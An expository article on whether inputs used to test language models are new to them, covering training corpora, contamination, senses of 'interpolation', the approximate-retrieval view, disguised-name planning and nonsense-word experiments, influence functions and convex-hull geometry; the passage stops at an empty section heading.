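# Interpolation, extrapolation and whether the inputs used to test language models are new to them

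## What it means for a test input to be new

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers fit it to a very large collection of writing, then they and others test it on questions, puzzles and programming tasks to find out what it can do. In the plainest sense, a test input is new if it did not occur in that collection. But a question that is absent word for word can still be present in another wording, or as a special case of a problem that some document solves in general. It can also look unusual by one measure and ordinary by another, and part of the dispute over whether language models go beyond their training text is about which measure to use.

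Novelty matters to the argument that a model must contain some internal structure that produces its answers if it succeeds on far more inputs than it could have stored. Success is weaker evidence of such structure if the inputs were close to stored ones, since recalling one of those and adjusting it a little would have worked too.

### Tokens, training and the training corpus

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4, a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Given the tokens so far, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary a probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really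 came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of

−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

over the positions i in the training text. This average is the loss, and the whole procedure is next-token prediction. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and starts again. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes storing a passage from picking up a regularity. Both lower the loss.

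Developers train language models in stages, and the later stages often resemble the tests more closely. The best documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics. A second stage, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and a third adds 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents. In post-training, the developers train the model first on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check scores the attempts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via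 Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the amount used in pretraining.

These later stages are small but targeted. More than half of the midtraining tokens are labeled "synthetic", which means that a program or another language model generated or rewrote them. Some of this data was based on MATH, a benchmark (standard test) made up of competition problems. For each of the 7,500 problems in the training portion of MATH, the Olmo team generated 100 similar ones, with solutions. A short trial run on equal parts of this material and web text raised the model's score on MATH by 13.2 points. Using the training portion in this way is allowed, but anyone who searched only the pretraining data for problems similar to a MATH test problem would miss the closest ones. So "training corpus" here means all the text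 a model was trained on, including the examples used after pretraining.

Even a very large training corpus contains only a tiny fraction of possible texts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports pretraining its biggest model on 33 trillion tokens, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁵¹ different strings of ten tokens. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the comparison shows why a string that never occurred in training is easy to find and proves little by itself.

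### Training data, test data and the training distribution

In the standard machine learning procedure, researchers set aside a random part of a dataset, train a model on the rest and test it on the part they set aside. Theorists call good performance on this held-out part "statistical generalization". Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that this notion assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. The training distribution describes how likely each input is under the process that produced the training corpus, and the corpus is one finite sample from that process.

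This picture fits language models badly. Different people write the benchmark and assemble the training corpus, often from the same internet, so the two can overlap without anyone planning it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) go so far as to write in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that true hold-out, a strict and verified separation of training from test data, "has never been tried".

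Developers partly determine the distribution. The Olmo team began with 38.7 billion filtered web documents, two thirds of which were exact copies of others. After removing these, along with near copies and repeated passages, the team kept 9.7 billion. It then reintroduced some repetition, including up to seven copies of the web pages that a quality classifier ranked highest, and gave extra weight to science and software. Material that is common in such a corpus is therefore not necessarily common on the web, let alone in speech.

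An input can be absent from the training corpus and still be in-distribution. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small model on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A particular long string of this form may never have appeared in training, but it is in-distribution because the process that generated the training data could have produced it. The prompt "abaa" is out-of-distribution because it breaks the rule that no a follows a b, so the process gives it a probability of zero. The researchers gave the model eight-letter prompts that broke this rule and checked whether the completed strings contained equal numbers of a's and b's. On average, 43.7% did. Two further models, trained with additional helpful or harmful examples, reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on this check. Good performance on test data from the training distribution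 therefore does not determine how a model will behave outside it.

In ordinary language, being out of distribution is a matter of degree. Nobody can write down the distribution behind trillions of tokens of web text, and almost any sentence has some probability under it, however small.

Another way to measure novelty is by the distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model assigns to a text or image so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Spiesberger and colleagues use it to search the Olmo 3 corpus for texts related to test problems. They found it insufficient on its own, because two texts about the same topic can score high while posing different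 problems, so they also had a language model judge a sample of the closest matches. The distance between two texts also depends on which model computed their embeddings.

### Three uses of "interpolation"

Suppose someone reads a garden thermometer every two hours from 8:00 to 16:00, records 11, 14, 18, 19 and 17 degrees, and wants to draw a curve through the five points.

In everyday scientific use, interpolating means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolating means estimating one beyond them. If a thermometer is read at intervals from 8:00 to 16:00, estimating the temperature at 13:00 from the readings on either side is interpolation, and estimating it at 22:00 is extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites work from the 1940s by the mathematicians Kolmogorov and Wiener, who used extrapolation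 to mean predicting the future of a random process and interpolation to mean filling gaps in its past. The paper's own definition covers any number of coordinates. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside or on the boundary of the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For the thermometer, the hull is the period from 8:00 to 16:00. With hundreds of coordinates, almost no new point falls inside the hull.

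Learning theorists also use "interpolation" to mean fitting every training point exactly. A polynomial with five coefficients can interpolate all five temperature readings in this sense, while a straight line cannot. This meaning doesn't depend on where a new input falls relative to the training data. The same polynomial is extrapolating when it predicts the temperature at 22:00, and its answer of 53 degrees is absurd.

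Theorists say a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly or nearly so. Many different parameter settings then reach the lowest possible training loss, and the open question is how well the chosen one does on test data. Such a model reproduces the noise in its training examples along with the pattern, which need not ruin its predictions, though older statistical intuition expected it to. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) describes how test error peaks when a model first becomes complex enough to fit all its training data and can then fall again as parameters increase, a curve known as double descent. Some of this literature uses the name "benign overfitting", and *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) criticizes it for treating "overfitting" and "interpolation" as interchangeable.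 Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the interpolation regime with their geometric definition.

The third use is looser and covers any answer that mixes known cases. For example, one could guess the temperature at 22:00 by averaging the two latest readings, with three times as much weight on the last, which gives 17.5 degrees. This guess is a mixture of known cases, although 22:00 lies outside the range of the readings and the method fits no curve to them. People who say that language models "merely interpolate" often mean something like this. Spiesberger and colleagues describe one version, the "approximate retrieval" view, in which some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. The method of combining is exact for temperatures but much less definite for documents, since it is not obvious what the average of two proofs would be.

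The three uses of "interpolation" differ even on five thermometer readings, so a claim that a model interpolates can't be tested until the term is defined. In the sections below, "interpolation" always has the first meaning, with the convex hull as its boundary. Blending is called "approximate retrieval", and exact fit to the training data isn't discussed further.

### Open and closed corpora

Applying any measure of novelty directly requires access to the training corpus, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) sort current models into three tiers. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, are available only through the companies' own services. Open-weight models, including Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, have public parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them, but their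 developers only partly disclose the training data. For models in the third tier, including Olmo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, the developers also publish the training data and recipe.

The middle tier is less useful for judging novelty than its name suggests. DeepSeek's report describes the architecture of its models in great detail, but it describes its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens only by broad category: mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". Readers cannot use these categories to check whether the corpus contained a particular test question.

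Disclosure is not clearly improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. That comparison calls for some caution because the researchers changed many of the indicators and the set of companies between the two editions. In the 2025 edition alone, training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses.

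Direct checks therefore rely on models with open data, especially Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues chose it for their main experiments so that they would know exactly what the model had seen. Even so, a full search takes a lot of computing time. Embedding all of the post-training data and a random one per cent of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, took them two days on eight high-end processors. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* estimates that the whole pretraining corpus is about 23.7 terabytes. Embedding all of it at the same pace would take those processors about half a year.

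Results on Olmo 3 also may not apply to the leading models. Its versions have 7 or 32 billion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model, and its corpus is less than a fifth the size of DeepSeek-V4's. If a search finds a close relative of a test problem in Olmo's corpus, a larger corpus from the same web probably contains one too. But failing to find one is only weak evidence that a corpus more than five times as big, with a different selection of books, code and synthetic problems, also lacks one.

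Donaghy and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot prove that a published corpus is complete or that it produced a published model, because a second training run on the same data ends with slightly different parameters. The parameters differ because computers round the results of arithmetic and different hardware adds numbers in a different order. The researchers work for the company Gensyn and offer a small model of their own as the remedy. Studies of novelty in Olmo 3 have to trust the developers' list of training data, but this still requires far less guesswork than studying a model whose list is unpublished.

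## Approximate retrieval: the view that models rebuild answers from what they have read

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, set out the approximate retrieval view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word or token from the n − 1 before it. By his count, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3,001-gram model.

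A database uses an index to find a record and return it whole, but language models have no index of documents. Kambhampati argues that they reconstruct a continuation of the prompt word by word, using probabilities fitted to the training text, so there is no guarantee that they will reproduce even a text they were trained on. He thinks this explains both their apparent creativity and their false statements, because a process that mixes pieces of many texts will sometimes produce a good new sentence and sometimes an invented fact.

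Kambhampati contrasts this with principled reasoning, which often requires searching through possible solutions and checking that the answer is correct. A correct answer looks the same whether it was retrieved or reasoned out. His example is the job interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may have tested candidates' reasoning when it was new, but now it mostly tests whether they have studied lists of interview questions. A model trained on much of the web has processed many such lists.

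The thesis holds that a model's answers come from stored patterns and that the model cannot establish that they are correct. Good results on problems that don't closely resemble any in the training corpus would count against the first claim, but they would not show that a model can verify its own answers. Kambhampati cites two studies from his group in which performance got worse when models checked their own work, and he recommends pairing a model with an external program that verifies its proposals.

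One of his arguments makes it hard to test the claim about where answers come from. If further training on planning problems improved a model's plans, he writes, it would only have converted planning into retrieval from memory. Developers now routinely train models on problems with checkable answers, as the Olmo team did in its reinforcement learning stage. If every gain from such training counts as retrieval, no test result can count against the view. The view can be tested only if its proponents specify where retrieval should fail.

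### Retrieving texts, formulas and programs

A literal n-gram model would rarely have an answer to a long prompt, because the same prompt has almost never occurred before and so the model has no record of what followed it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that language models avoid this problem by treating different-looking contexts as similar and pooling what followed them, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing lets a model give a sensible answer to a prompt absent from its training corpus. It also determines which differences between contexts the model ignores.

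*Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), a talk that expands on the earlier essay, describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". Shalizi accepts that models produce text they could never have memorized. He argues that they can do this because they have learned formulas, such as templates, tropes, conventions and genres. Much of human culture is formulaic too, including oral epics, scientific papers and the plots of stories. When someone asks a model for a job application letter, the result draws on hundreds or thousands of earlier letters without copying any one of them. Shalizi doesn't regard this as original problem-solving. He expects models to learn approximations to many patterns, often shortcuts that work very badly out of distribution.

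François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzle tests, thinks of the stored items as small programs. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he compares a language model to a database of millions of learned operations that turn one text into another. A prompt selects an operation and supplies its input. For example, "Rewrite this paragraph as a sonnet" selects an operation that can be applied to a paragraph nobody has seen before. On this view, a model has little trouble with new inputs but struggles with a task that needs a new program. Chollet later argued that OpenAI's o3 model partly overcame this limit because it searches for a suitable chain of steps while answering.

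*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system with a literal store of this kind. Its developers split existing worked solutions into 32 million pairs, each with a subquestion and a routine for answering it. While working on a problem, the model writes out its current subquestion, retrieves matching routines and continues with them in its context. Adding the store improved performance on difficult reasoning tasks, so the model on its own either lacked some useful routines or failed to apply them.

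These accounts predict different failures. If a model stores sequences of words, it should do much worse when the words of a familiar problem are replaced. If it stores programs, the same program should still work on the renamed problem, and the model should fail where no stored program fits. Shalizi's account makes less definite predictions because a formula can be as specific as the opening of a cover letter or as general as the method for long division. Every version would be in doubt if a model reliably solved problems whose method of solution is absent from its training corpus, but nobody can confirm the absence when the corpus is closed. Renaming is a more practical test, although it tests only the versions in which retrieval depends on particular words.

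### A model that retrieves literally

Retrieval has an exact meaning in the nearest-neighbour language model, introduced by Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) in *Generalization through Memorization*. The researchers run an ordinary trained model over a body of text. At every position they store the embedding that the model computes for the preceding context, together with the token that came next. For a new context x, the system computes an embedding in the same way and finds the k stored contexts closest to it. It then derives a probability for each possible next token y from those neighbours:

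p_kNN(y | x) = (sum of exp(−dᵢ) over the neighbours followed by y) / (sum of exp(−dᵢ) over all k neighbours)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the new context and the i-th neighbour, so closer neighbours count for more. The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary model's own probability:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and the ordinary model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45, "Canberra" 0.35 and all other tokens together 0.20. The system finds three neighbours. "Australia's capital city is", at distance 1, and "The Australian parliament meets in", at distance 2, were both followed by "Canberra". "The largest city in Australia is", also at distance 2, was followed by "Sydney". The weights are exp(−1) = 0.368 for the first neighbour and exp(−2) = 0.135 for each of the other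 two, which add up to about 0.639. "Canberra" gets (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.639 = 0.79 from the neighbours, and "Sydney" gets 0.21. With λ = 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.46 for "Canberra" and 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.39 for "Sydney", so the stored text has changed the most likely answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

On its own, the retrieval part gives zero probability to any token that followed none of the neighbours. It can still produce sentences that occur in no document, because the system looks for new neighbours after every token and can take each word from a different place. This is close to what Kambhampati describes. However, the similarity measure comes from a trained model, and judging which contexts are similar may be much of the difficulty. Retrieval will fail when the words change if the embeddings group contexts by shared words, but if they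 group problems by logical form, a problem in unfamiliar words can have a familiar one as its neighbour. Calling a system retrieval-based is therefore not very informative without specifying which contexts it treats as similar.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from 18.65 to 16.12. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The store contained only text that the ordinary model had already been trained on. If that model had perfect access to its training text, retrieving passages from it should not have helped, so the result supports Kambhampati's point that models lack exact recall.

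*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports an attempt to get the same benefit without a store. The researchers continued training a model until it overfitted the training text, then mixed its predictions with those of the original. This helped very little because the overfitted model had become much worse at predicting other tokens. This suggests that explicit retrieval does more than strengthen the memorization that ordinary training produces.

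An experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues is more favourable to the retrieval view. A model trained on 100 million tokens that could look up similar contexts in a store of 1.6 billion tokens predicted text better than a model trained on 3 billion. Lookup can therefore replace a good deal of training. But the experiment measured average performance on ordinary prose, where the next word often depends on a name or a stock phrase, so it doesn't show how models solve problems that take many dependent steps.

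### Planning problems with disguised names

In Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research, a robot hand has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only blocks with nothing on top of them. A language model receives the rules, the starting arrangement and the goal, and writes a list of moves. A program then checks whether every move is legal and whether the last one reaches the goal.

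Kambhampati and his group tested GPT-3 on such problems in 2022 and its successors a year later. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 30% of the Blocksworld problems and did worse in other domains. The group then disguised the names of the actions and objects. The same moves still solve each problem, and conventional planning programs still solve the problems easily, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. Kambhampati took this as a sign that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had come from better retrieval, not from planning.

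Later work distinguishes misleading names (English words with the wrong meaning) from random ones. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for direct language-model planners with both kinds of name. These figures don't apply to the strongest reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several such models 360 newly generated problems, 45 from each of eight domains. The problems were much harder than those in PlanBench, a benchmark from Kambhampati's group. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while the new ones had up to 477. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a validation program checked its plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all names of actions, relations and objects.

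| Model | All domains, ordinary names (of 360) | All domains, random strings (of 360) | Blocksworld, ordinary names (of 45) | Blocksworld, random strings (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
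| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 shows the old pattern, succeeding a few times with ordinary names and never with random strings. When random strings replaced the names, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its successes, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Ordinary names still help, but the best models can now succeed without them.

The disguise didn't always hide the domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never identified the other four. Recognizing a domain could have let it draw on solutions from its training corpus. But under the disguise, the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. So recognition doesn't explain why it did so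 well, unless the model also recognized the other four domains without writing this down.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the predicates in planning problems, the terms for properties and relations such as "clear" or "on", while leaving the solutions unchanged. In Blocksworld, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The tested model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed moves and more moves that the rules did not allow.

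Part of this drop in score may come from the extra work of keeping unfamiliar names apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro used considerably more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *EvoPlan*, which combines a language model with symbolic methods, had most difficulty with misleading names when it ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and it needed a larger allowance of reasoning tokens to get past a 70% success rate. A lower score on disguised problems can therefore reflect too few reasoning tokens as well as failed retrieval.

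The newest of these models therefore do much better on Kambhampati's proposed test than his thesis suggested. A defender could answer that developers have since trained models on planning problems and that the models now retrieve methods. There is some support for this in Blocksworld, where Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This behaviour fits Chollet's store of programs well. But a general strategy does not specify the particular moves. To carry it out over hundreds of steps, the model must keep track of where the blocks are, and it cannot retrieve those positions from text it has read when the researchers have just generated the arrangement.

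These results are consistent with Kambhampati's claim about guarantees. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems even with ordinary names, and telling its valid plans from the invalid ones required an external checker. Conventional planners also fail to solve many problems, but the plans they return are valid.

### Passages with nonsense words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, similarly disguised ordinary prose. They replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words with invented strings and asked models to translate the result into normal English. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and small words such as "the" and "if". Given enough context, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence was "He dragged a second chair".

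One passage explained that US federal law overrides state law, using a Massachusetts rule about labels on hearing aids as its example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle but gave an example about cigarette labels. The researchers never saw a model recover the hearing aids, which suggests that the models were reconstructing a plausible passage rather than finding the original. One would expect such substitutions if Kambhampati's account is right.

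To rule out recall of the original, the researchers also used texts too new to be in any training corpus, including a sports report that they tested on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the subject as American football and correctly restored a phrase about 88 receptions for 884 yards, helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in place. But its translation named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth".

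A recent Reddit post asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. Given a disguised version of the post, OpenAI's o3 translated it as a question about whether the seasoning MSG was safe. When the researchers left only the word "Netherlands" undisguised, o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that was otherwise very close to the original.

Lupyan and Yang (2026) measured the effect systematically in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*. They disguised 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, and had GPT-5.1 translate them. They scored each translation by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a randomly chosen other passage of the same genre. The gap is clear but not enormous, and they warn that a translation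 with a middling score can get many details wrong. Replacing every content word with "BLANK", which also hides which words recur, did not significantly change the average.

To check for recall, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages, each pair on the same subject. One passage came from a source known to be in OpenAI's training corpus, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The average similarity was 0.69 for the known texts and 0.61 for the essays, a difference that was not statistically reliable. With only nine pairs, a moderate advantage for known texts remains quite possible. But one essay scored 0.92, while the Wikipedia excerpt on the same subject scored 0.54, so a high score clearly does not require recall of the passage itself.

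Retrieval does help in extreme cases. In the best translation in the main experiment, GPT-5.1 restored an excerpt from Dickens's *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.99. The model evidently retrieved the text even though nearly all the content words were missing. This also shows that the renaming in the planning experiments makes retrieval harder without ruling it out.

Early models failed on disguised Blocksworld while later ones coped with nonsense prose, and much of that difference comes from the models rather than the tasks. Lupyan and Yang found that models trained only on next-token prediction could not do the translation task at all, that those also trained to follow instructions but not to reason did it badly, and that only reasoning models succeeded. GPT-4, one of the early models, was not a reasoning model. Among models of the same generation, the results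 for planning and prose look much more alike.

Translation also tolerates more error than planning. A passage contains many overlapping clues, and a translation with several wrong words can still score well, whereas one illegal move invalidates a whole plan. A translator has to produce the most plausible text that fits a given frame, which is close to approximate retrieval, while a planner has to follow rules that apply whatever the objects are called. High scores on disguised planning problems are therefore better evidence against retrieval than fluent translations are.

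Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reject comparisons of language models to parrots and databases, since nobody can look up the meaning of a sentence made of invented words. They don't reject pattern matching, which they consider central to human thought as well. Their results rule out retrieval that depends on shared content words, but not retrieval by abstract patterns such as Shalizi's formulas.

### Tracing answers to training documents

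The experiments with disguised words infer the role of stored text from changes in the prompt. Influence functions approach the question from the side of the training corpus. They estimate how a model's loss on a particular answer would change if its developers removed one training document and trained the model again. Since nobody can repeat the training for every document, researchers use an approximation:

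influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document and q is the prompt with its answer. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss on a text changes with each parameter of the model, and the matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Roughly, the score is high when changing the parameters to make z more likely would also make q more likely.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages mostly shared words with the prompt in the smaller models, but more often shared its theme in the largest. Influence fell to almost nothing when a passage's key phrases appeared in reverse order, so even the thematic connections depended partly on wording. The models had only been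 pretrained. Because the patterns varied with size, the researchers were unsure how far the findings applied to the larger model behind the assistant whose answers they examined.

Shalizi cites this work as evidence that generative AI is information retrieval. But the influence of particular documents on a model's answers isn't enough to establish that. If a model had learned a correct procedure for addition, its answers would also depend on the documents from which it learned the procedure. The contents of the influential documents are more useful evidence.

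Laura Ruis and colleagues examined this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked a sample of pretraining documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems. For the factual questions, a document containing the answer was often among the most influential. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 30 to 55% of cases, based on the top 500 documents for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answers. They tended to demonstrate a method, for example with a formula or code, and the same documents often influenced answers to different problems of one type. This suggests that the models recalled facts from specific documents but drew on general methods for mathematics,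 which is closer to Chollet's picture than to reconstructing stored answers.

This finding is only as reliable as the method behind it, which has well-known problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models, and the matrix H is far too large to compute exactly. Even an exact calculation would miss the combined effects of groups of documents. If a thousand pages contain the same answer, removing one changes almost nothing, so each page may get a low score even though the model depends on them collectively. The method could miss answers that occur in many wordings (semantic duplicates) for the same reason.

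Tests of the approximations have given mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor performance on three tasks. Simply comparing the internal representations of texts identified the relevant training data better. In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model with all the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and another without them. This let them check whether the model had learned the property from those sentences, and then whether influence functions could find them. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property. The models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

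Researchers can also test the retrieval view directly, without influence scores, by removing text from the training corpus and retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The resulting models still handled the construction, apparently because they had learned from related ones. By contrast, when Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training text, the models learned how to use a word from direct examples but failed to work it out from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent generalization in deletion experiments comes from leftover word combinations that raise accuracy modestly above chance. So even with full control over the training corpus, it is hard to be sure that nothing closely related to the test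 remains in it.

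## The convex hull, and why almost every input falls outside it

Searching or editing a training corpus is slow, and it leaves doubts about what the corpus still contains. The convex hull gives a purely geometric test of novelty that needs only the positions of the training points. Almost every input to a modern model falls outside the hull and so counts as new. The mathematics is sound, but we can infer much less from it about language models than the word "extrapolation" suggests, so it does not refute the retrieval view as easily as it seems to.

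### The hull in two dimensions and in d

The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, if each point were a nail in a board and a rubber band were stretched around all the nails, the hull would be the band and everything inside it.

If the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), their convex hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside, because it is half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the other two. The point (3, 3) is outside, even though both of its coordinates are within the training data's range of 0 to 4. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the training points, whose coordinates add up to at most 4, so its coordinates also add up to at most 4, while those of (3, 3) add up to 6.

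The definition is the same for points with d coordinates. A new point x is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if there are weights αᵢ such that

x = α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_N = 1

The same set of weights has to reproduce all d coordinates, so adding a coordinate can move a point out of the hull but never into it. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has 784 coordinates, so the weights must satisfy 784 conditions at once.

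As with (3, 3), a new point is outside the hull if it lies farther out in some direction than every training point. Such a direction exists for every point outside the hull, and programs that test whether a point is in the hull look for one.

### How many training points a hull needs

Suppose each of the d coordinates of a training point is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a point from the centre is then a sum of d squares, each averaging 1, so a typical point lies about √d from the centre.

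For a new point x at that distance, we can draw the plane through x at right angles to the line from the centre to x. If every training point lay on the centre's side of the plane, every weighted average of them would too, and x, which is on the plane, could not be one of these averages. So x can be in the hull only if at least one training point lies on the plane or beyond it.

How far a training point reaches in the direction of x is a single number, and for Gaussian data this number follows the bell curve whatever the direction is. The chance that one particular training point reaches the plane is therefore P(Z ≥ √d), where Z is a draw from the bell curve. The chance that at least one of N points does so is at most N times as large:

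P(x is in the hull) ≤ N · P(Z ≥ √d)

With N = 10¹³, or ten trillion points, the bound works out as follows.

| d | √d | P(Z ≥ √d) | Bound for N = 10¹³ | e^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 148 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁵ | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.2 × 10²¹ |

In 100 dimensions, a new point at the typical distance from the centre has less than a one in ten billion chance of falling inside the hull. Some new points lie closer, but only about 0.2% lie within a distance of 8, and the chance for any point farther out is at most 0.6%. A randomly drawn new point therefore has less than a 1% chance of falling inside.

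In 10 and 30 dimensions the bound is uninformative because it is greater than 1, and no probability exceeds 1. The last column of the table is more useful in these cases. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives a threshold of about e^(d/2) points for Gaussian data. The hull contains almost none of the distribution when there are many fewer points than this, and almost all of it when there are many more. The result holds in the limit of large d, so it is only a rough guide for small d. But ten trillion points exceed the threshold by so much in 10 and 30 dimensions that nearly every new point will be inside the hull. By the same rule, ten trillion points stop being enough at around 60 dimensions.

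The argument also works for distributions other than the Gaussian. The half-space depth of a point x is the smallest share of the distribution on one side of any plane through x. The chance that N random points enclose x is at most N times this depth. Giannopoulos and Tziotziou (2025), in *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures*, cite a proof that the average depth shrinks exponentially with the dimension d for every log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distributions on a ball or a cube. They also prove that, for some constant C, exp(C · d ln d) points are always enough to enclose almost all of the distribution.

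Real data may not follow a log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has a single peak, while photographs of cats and cars, or English and Chinese sentences, probably form separate clusters. Researchers therefore have to measure whether real inputs fall outside the hull.

### A threshold that answers another question

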